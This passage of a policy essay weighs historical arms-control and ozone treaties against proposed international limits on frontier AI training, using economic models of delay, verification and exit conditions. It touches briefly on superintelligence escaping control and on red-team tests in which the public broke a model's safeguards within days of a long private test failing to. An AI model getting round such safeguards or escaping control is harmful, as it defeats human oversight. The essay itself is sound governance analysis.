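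An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, before inspectors had found it. The IAEA then confirmed a violation, and years of sanctions and negotiation led to a 2015 agreement that limited the programme. The United States withdrew in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied, and Iran gradually stopped complying. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Supporters of MIRI's draft treaty could cite the bombing as a precedent for its "protective actions". But the case is also a warning, because the most powerful party abandoned a working agreement after a change of president.

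### Chemicals that destroy ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Countries have since eliminated about 99% of the production and use of these chemicals, which makes the protocol the most successful agreement discussed here.

Several conditions favoured the Montreal Protocol. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could earn money from the substitutes. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, so a country that refused to join risked losing suppliers and customers. Rich members paid poorer ones to convert their factories. Scientists had also announced in 1985 that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which frightened the public.

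The protocol also survived a serious violation. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that global emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, when they should have been falling. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced around half of the increase to eastern China, where investigators found foam makers using illegal supplies. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen to roughly their earlier level.

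Nobody had to enter a Chinese factory to detect that violation, because the wind carried the emissions across the border. AI training releases nothing into the air that would reveal it in the same way. Detection also took about six years. That delay was tolerable for the ozone layer, because the damage builds up slowly, but in the same time an AI developer could complete some twenty forbidden training runs of a hundred days each.

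The first ozone agreement, the Vienna Convention of 1985, committed its members to research and left binding cuts for later. Finke thinks this order would be wrong for AI, which is advancing exponentially. Finke wants restrictions to start at once, while experts work out the conditions for relaxing them.

### The biologists' pause

In July 1974 a group of prominent biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried about creating bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from cancer-causing viruses. No law or inspectors enforced the pause, but as far as anyone knows, biologists kept to it. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions. The next year the National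 Institutes of Health, which funded much American biology, made detailed rules a condition of its grants.

This is the best precedent for the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023, and the differences between the two help explain why the AI pause never happened. The biologists were a small community who read one another's papers and depended on a few funders. They gave up some months of work that nobody could yet sell. Frontier AI companies would give up revenue, and their investors care more about returns than about the companies' standing among scientists.

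The rules that followed did carry a penalty. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without his university's approval and lost research grants as a result. But the rules bound only people who took federal money, so private companies could choose whether to follow them.

The fears proved largely exaggerated, and the authorities relaxed the rules within a few years. Sceptics of AI limits can take this as a case of experts overestimating a danger, while supporters can say that biologists stopped early, found that the danger was small and carried on with little lost. Both readings are fair, but the supporters' lesson depends on the fact that biologists could study the danger safely in small experiments. It is less clear that AI researchers can do the same.

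### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The newest case also involves AI: autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. States have discussed them for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November the parties told a group of experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They put off deciding whether it will be binding.

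The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but under the consensus rule any single state could block one. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it.

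The same convention banned permanently blinding lasers in 1995, and Scharre and Lamberth consider that ban remarkably successful so far. They find that whether states will give up a weapon depends mainly on its military value. Armies could do without blinding lasers, but they expect to need autonomous weapons. States that want a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the convention, as states did for landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty.

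A compute cap negotiated this slowly would be useless. If methods improved threefold each year, the computation needed for a given ability would fall about 14-million-fold (3¹⁵) in the 15 years between the first talks and the deadline for the draft.

### How AI compares

The table gives a rough judgment of each case on five features that seem to have helped.

| | Few producers | Visible activity | Substitutes | Shared fear | Trade or funding penalties | Result |
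|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Yes | Yes | Yes | Of the cost | No | Held for 14 years |
| Biological weapons | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Huge secret violation |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | One member built a bomb |
| Ozone chemicals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 99% phased out |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Later | Pause kept, then relaxed |
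| Autonomous weapons | No | No | No | Partly | No | No rules yet |
| Frontier AI | For now | Partly | Disputed | Not yet | Possible | |

The ozone agreement is the only one with all five features, and it has worked best. Six cases are too few to show which feature matters most. Substitutes helped the ozone agreement but weakened the naval one.

**Producers.** The small number of producers supports the case for limits, since a few firms make the chips and nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. But a lower limit would have to cover more producers. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only four times their proposed cap, so many companies well behind the frontier could break it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that AI is also much easier to copy than a bomb once someone releases the weights. *Toward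 Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) says an agreement is harder to hold together when more actors can get the technology, especially if one defection gives others a reason to defect.

A large data centre is about as easy to find as a shipyard, but what happens inside is much harder to see. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is fairly hopeful that the problems facing AI inspectors, such as protecting secrets and counting dual-use items across a whole country, would be similar to those facing nuclear inspectors. It also expected states to be less willing to pay for verification, because AI security was then a low priority.

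Coe and Vaynman's model shows how much detection a treaty needs. A state considers arming in secret. In each period its attempt succeeds with probability λ, and if it fails, the other side detects it with probability τ. Let *S* be the most that the other side can offer as a reward for compliance, *G* the gain from acquiring the weapon and *k* the cost of trying. If one ignores the discount on future gains, a deal can hold when

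[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*.

If λ = 10%, *S* = 10 and *k* = 1, the other side has to detect at least 33% of failed attempts when *G* is 50, and at least 89% when *G* is 100. When *G* is above 110, even detecting every failed attempt is not enough. A government that expects superintelligence to bring overwhelming power will assign *G* a very high value.

More intrusive inspections make violations easier to detect, but they also reveal military secrets, and at some point the inspected state will feel safer without the deal. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, although it had little to hide, because it feared that the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The same worry would arise wherever a data centre served both an AI company and an army.

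**Substitutes.** MIRI's treaty would let people keep using existing models and specialised systems, which its supporters can argue would provide much of what customers want. Opponents reply that nothing replaces a more capable general-purpose model. The Center for a New American Security's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine, which have countless civilian uses. States that want to limit a military technology also want to keep its civilian benefits, a dilemma that *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines across many technologies. Substitutes look adequate today because current models are so useful, but they will look less so if a forbidden model could cure diseases that the permitted ones can't.

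**Fear.** *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. A common objection in these studies is that governments have no shared view of AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Finke is more hopeful, noting that leading AI figures from the United States and China have signed a statement that compares the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war. But scientists' signatures alone did not produce the nuclear treaties. Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed six years later. The break-ins of summer 2026 were alarming but have not frightened presidents in the same way.

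**Penalties.** A coalition that controlled the chip supply could threaten outsiders with a stronger penalty than the ozone agreement's trade ban, because outsiders would have nowhere else to buy chips. The threat would work well against a small country, less well against China, which is building its own supply chain, and not at all against the United States. Governments may also be reluctant to use the penalties they have. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The slow Western response to Biopreparat fits this complaint, but the long sanctions on Iran do not.

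The table omits military value because, for superintelligence, it depends on whether anyone could control the system. The record suggests that states would not give up a superintelligence they could control. One they couldn't control would be more like a plague that infects the country that releases it. States have found it easier to renounce weapons of that kind, though some will build them anyway, as the Soviet Union did. The historical evidence is therefore more encouraging to people who already believe that superintelligence would escape control.

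### The agreements that nobody signed

All of this evidence is seriously biased toward the easier cases, because states mostly sign agreements that they expect to be able to live with. Suppose 100 technologies needed restraint, and states signed treaties on only the ten easiest, and eight of those treaties held. The success rate would appear to be 80%. If only a fifth of treaties on the other 90 would have held, the true rate for all 100 would be 26%, and a new technology like AI might be among those 90.

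Coe and Vaynman avoid some of this bias by also studying failures to agree. Their three cases are Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Most of the deals the superpowers did make covered only weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

The most relevant failure is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China makes the same complaint about Amodei's proposal to slow down while withholding chips. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers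 were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop anyone else from getting the bomb. On this view, countries are more likely to reach an AI agreement as equals than while one has a clear lead.

The bias can also make restraint look harder to achieve than it is. Historians rarely study cases of quiet restraint, in which no country pursued a dangerous technology and no treaty was needed. People also tend to attempt treaties when a problem is severe, so a poor record may reflect the difficulty of the cases more than the weakness of treaties.

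Political conditions can also change faster than technology. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously discussed proposals that would normally have seemed naive, because the bomb had shocked them. Vaynman, in a 2026 book on arms control, finds that uncertainty caused by political change inside a rival country, such as a new leader or social unrest, can also make an agreement possible. These opportunities are brief and hard to predict, which supports MIRI's case for preparing a treaty in advance.

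## What restraint costs, and how it would end

A government that holds back more capable AI gives up the benefits it would have brought people in the meantime. Critics also expect a ban to give its enforcers too much power, require surveillance of researchers and computers, push work into secrecy, and let chips and ideas accumulate, allowing a sudden jump in AI capability once the ban ends. Most of these drawbacks grow the longer a limit lasts, so what would end it matters a great deal.

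### Delayed medicine and growth

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, old age and other causes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once, with a chance *x* that it kills everyone, would then raise average life expectancy if

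(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%.

That figure depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33% (1 − 40/60). The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, whereas most supporters of restraint want to launch later. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, for example, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and argued that people have to avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the growth.

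People would also lose less under restraint if specialised AI, which MIRI's treaty would allow, could deliver some of the medical benefits. Bostrom's own reasoning supports this. If people could foresee treatments that cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years, because most people alive today could still expect to live to see it. But he doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are without superintelligence.

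### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose a delay of *T* years forgoes a benefit *b* each year, and a catastrophe would cause a loss *L*. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than

*bT* / *L*.

On a very optimistic view, AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, so a ten-year delay would lead to 600 million deaths that AI would have prevented. If *L* is the eight billion people alive today, the delay breaks even when it cuts the risk by 7.5 percentage points. A government that expected the delay to cut the risk from 20% to 10% should accept it, but one that expected a cut from 10% to 5% should not. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the break-even falls to 0.75 points and both governments should accept the delay.

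Counting future generations changes the answer even more. If extinction would mean the loss of 800 billion present and future lives, the break-even under the optimistic view of AI is 0.075 points, and almost any delay that improves safety is worthwhile. The 800 billion figure is arbitrary, but it is only a hundred times the present population.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. When the paper was discussed on the LessWrong forum, a critic complained that lines like the surgery comparison leave out the assumption they depend on. Häggström's *Full speed ahead* calls the paper's support for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. In Bostrom's defence, voters and governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. But many parents would object to gambling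 with their children's lives at a risk far below 97%, and Bostrom accepts that the old and sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy.

### How long to wait

Waiting helps only if researchers use the time to make AI safer. In Bostrom's basic model of timing, the risk from launching today is *p*, and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate *r*. People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before superintelligence and *m*₁ after it. The best wait, in years, is

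*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no wait at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, which gives these results:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 10% | No wait | No wait | 1.6 years |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
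| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Long waits make sense mainly when the danger is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. Waiting achieves little if the research is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast because the work is soon done.

But the model overstates deaths in the first few years. Its death rate of 1/40 implies 200 million deaths a year among the world's eight billion people, more than three times the real number. With the real rate of about 0.8%, the best wait at a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress rises from eight months to about 11 years. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, because people alive today would die at a rising rate as they aged.

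Counting every future generation would lengthen the wait again, but not indefinitely, because something else might destroy civilisation first. If that background risk were 0.1% a year, humanity would have the best chance of survival if it waited about 29 years, by which time the risk from AI would have fallen to about 0.9%. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily taking a risk of a few percent could become rational for humanity as a whole. Binder also warned that selfish actors who valued their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks.

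People who agree about the danger of AI and the pace of safety research could therefore favour a wait of eight months, 11 years or 29 years. But they might disagree about the pace of research during a halt. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers have the finished system to study, so he would build it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". MIRI's objection to a late halt applies here too, since the finished system may already be too dangerous to have.

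### Is slower progress safer?

The background risk matters because stopping progress is not safe either. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner separate the danger of having a technology from the danger of developing it. If a world stopped all progress while it had a 0.1% chance of destroying itself each year, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. If the danger comes from technologies people already have, faster progress can lower the total risk, because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous stage. They add that richer societies are willing to sacrifice more for safety.

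When the danger comes from development itself, the effect of speed is ambiguous. Suppose the risk per year is proportional to *speed*^ζ. The time needed for each advance is proportional to 1/*speed*, so the risk per advance is proportional to *speed*^(ζ − 1). Halving the speed then has these effects:

| ζ | Risk per advance at half speed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Doubles |
| 1 | Stays the same |
| 2 | Halves |

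A complete stop avoids this kind of risk whenever ζ is above zero. If superintelligence is dangerous mainly because building it might go wrong, the model supports building it slowly only if ζ is above 1 or people use the extra time to make it safer.

In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero, and that this rate may easily be high. This is a good argument against holding back technology in general. It is weaker against a limit on frontier AI, because they accept that delaying one dangerous technology while protective ones advance may reduce risk. For their main results, they also assume that governments respond sensibly to danger, and they warn that a bad enough policy failure could reverse the conclusion.

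### The jump when a cap is lifted

A cap on training doesn't stop companies from buying chips. If the computing power available to a developer doubled every six months, as it does in the economist Li Gan's models, it would grow about a thousandfold during a five-year pause. Bostrom fears that lifting the limit could then bring explosive advances to a world that had missed the chance to adapt to weaker systems first.

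*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) finds that the jump is not always harmful. It borrows the AI Futures Project's 18-month scenario, which begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that surpasses top experts at virtually everything. If development proceeds at full speed in this scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A 12-month pause at the beginning lowers it by almost five percentage points even if nobody learns anything about safety, because the developer later moves through the dangerous stages faster. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the developer spends the pause with a more dangerous model.

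These results assume that ζ is 1 for the risk from development. If ζ is higher, the rush after the pause adds danger and could cancel the benefit. Nobody has measured ζ for AI, so this possibility remains a serious worry.

A developer could do much better by using the pause for safety research. In one of Gan's policies, the developer uses all its computers for safety research for a year. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it can repeat the original 18-month path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and keep the rest on safety. This leaves a catastrophe risk of 8%, even if safety research is about 30% less productive than the scenario assumes. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything in the first two years. Gan's figures are illustrative, and nobody knows how productive safety research is. If research during a halt achieved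 no more than shutting the laboratories would, customers would still lose those services, but without most of the reduction in risk.

Governments could also reduce the jump by lifting the cap in steps. If they raised it fourfold a year, it would take about five years to go from MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to the 10²⁷ that a leading model of early 2026 probably needed. They could limit the stock of chips too. Scher and colleagues decided against destroying existing chips so that people could keep using current AI. They acknowledge that this leaves little warning if a country abandons the limits, whereas rebuilding the whole supply chain might take a decade or more.

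*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a stranger solution from the AI Futures Project. If its proposed agreement collapsed, the parties would destroy the computing power they had built since signing it. Each country might hold a switch that disables the other's new chips, or the United States might build data centres in Mongolia, and China in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without bloodshed. This would remove much of the reward for breaking the agreement, but each government would have to give its rival the power to disable or destroy some of its most valuable equipment.

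### Work that moves into secret

The growing stock of chips also makes a pause harder to keep. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader halts at the start, the follower needs 12 months of secret work to catch up. After a two-year mutual pause, the follower needs only 5.7 months, because it has more computing power and the leader's models have not improved. The leader then has less time to respond, so it needs more monitoring to deter cheating.

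In Gan's main example, after about 19 months, monitoring the agreement costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving that cost extends the agreement to about 32 months, still far short of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan. These figures depend on assumed payoffs, but a long pause will probably need limits on chips as well as on training.

Bostrom warns that a ban might move development underground, to less scrupulous states, or into the military if the law exempts national security. The AI Futures Project replies that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries can declare, and that a project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open projects. But 1% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips is about 200,000, enough to train a leading model of early 2026 in under five months if one group controlled them all. The reply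 also works less well for a halt than for a slowdown, because keeping up is easier for a secret project when the open ones have stopped.

Scher and colleagues concede that world leaders might one day have to choose between the risk that someone else secretly builds superintelligence and the risk of building it themselves. By then, the limit might have allowed years of safety research, or it might have moved the most dangerous work to the people least willing to discuss it.

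### Surveillance and concentrated power

The ban on research in MIRI's draft treaty would depend on governments keeping track of researchers. One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which used incentives instead of punishment to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. In a footnote, MIRI also suggests that governments might explore extending the law on crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence at everyone's expense.

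The research ban is a heavy burden on people who have mostly done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues defend it by arguing that governments would otherwise have to watch far more people. If training methods kept improving at the rate they cite, the treaty's limit of 16 unregistered chips would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years, and eventually people could train dangerous AI on home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their argument is sound if the ban works. If it fails, governments could end up watching both the researchers and everyone else.

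Bostrom fears that the machinery needed to enforce a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism. The MIRI team admits that authorities could abuse centralised data centres and the tracking of researchers, but argues that the present course is far more dangerous for democracy. If a private company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. The draft treaty would limit abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

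They are right that an unregulated race could concentrate far more power than any inspectorate would hold. But the danger they describe requires a superintelligence that obeys its owners, and they think nobody knows how to build one. They also use minimal oversight as the comparison for their treaty, rather than a licensing system that kept several companies in business. And the treaty would give the decisive powers to two governments, one of them a one-party state. The AI Futures Project would avoid a single global regulator by having each country regulate its own companies while the other countries check that it does. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its plan would also spread AI across more companies and countries. That would reduce the concentration of power but leave more sites to inspect.

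### What would end the limit

Bostrom also worries that a short moratorium could become permanent. Each time the date for resuming arrived, leaders might prefer to wait a little longer. Competition from a rival would normally end the waiting, but under a worldwide agreement there would be no rival. The length of the delay in the break-even formula is therefore uncertain. If a pause planned for ten years lasted fifty, the loss from delay would be five times as large.

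Past treaties offer little guidance on how limits on AI would end. Finke examined the main agreements on nuclear arms, biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none specified what achievement would end it. They mostly set a duration and rules for a country that wants to leave early. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms, for example, was to last 15 years, with five-year extensions. If a treaty has no exit rules, international law generally lets a country leave only with every party's consent or after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke suggests that an outsider with a realistic chance of building more advanced AI might count as such a change.

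A good condition for relaxing a limit, in Finke's view, should meet four criteria:

- **accuracy**, which means that it tracks the real danger even when people try to manipulate it;
- **sovereignty**, so that governments keep a plausible way out if they change their minds;
- **verifiability**, so that everyone can tell when the condition has been met;
- **precedent** in earlier agreements.

Finke ranks them in that order for governments that fear AI about as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and grades the main options as follows:

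| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition for ending | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

If a limit expires on a fixed date, nobody can dispute when it ends, but AI may be no safer by then. Companies that expected the limit to lapse could stockpile chips, prepare their training runs and start them as soon as it did. They would also know when to lobby against an extension.

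Progress in safety is a better condition for lifting the limit, and either experts or technical tests could judge it. Finke considers asking a council of experts whether lifting the limit would substantially raise the chance of a disaster such as human extinction over 25 years. Governments could game this by appointing experts who already agreed with them, and companies could offer the members jobs or research money. Even an honest council might be too cautious, since people would blame it for a disaster but rarely for a delayed cure. Governments may also not want outsiders to decide how much risk their citizens should bear.

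Technical milestones depend less on opinion. A treaty might require a mathematical proof that a system stays within safe limits, a full explanation of its outputs, or a model that resists all attempts to make it produce harmful material. But companies can build a system to pass a particular test. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours attacking a model, and no one managed to get harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that accepted the first result would have relaxed its limit too soon.

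Counting incidents has a similar problem. One database recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Someone who wanted to preserve the limit could cause a few more incidents, and a company that wanted to end the limit could conceal its own. Even an accurate record of safety under a limit is weak evidence of what more powerful models would do without one. A joint global project would let one government watch the work directly, but any country whose participation was essential could keep the limit in place by refusing to join.

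Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years at first. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The notice period is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members could respond before an outsider overtook them. But a member that already had the chips could wait out the four months and finish a hundred-day training run about seven months after giving notice. MIRI's proposal, which requires twelve months' notice and the surrender of large chip clusters, would make leaving much harder and joining less attractive.

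The rule for a deadlock may matter more than the conditions themselves, since experts could easily still disagree after five years. Finke's extension appears to need everyone's agreement, so a government that wanted to resume could refuse and let the limit lapse. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide instead. MIRI's draft has no end date, only a review every three years. The United States and China would both have to agree to lift the limits, so either could keep them in place unless the other withdrew.
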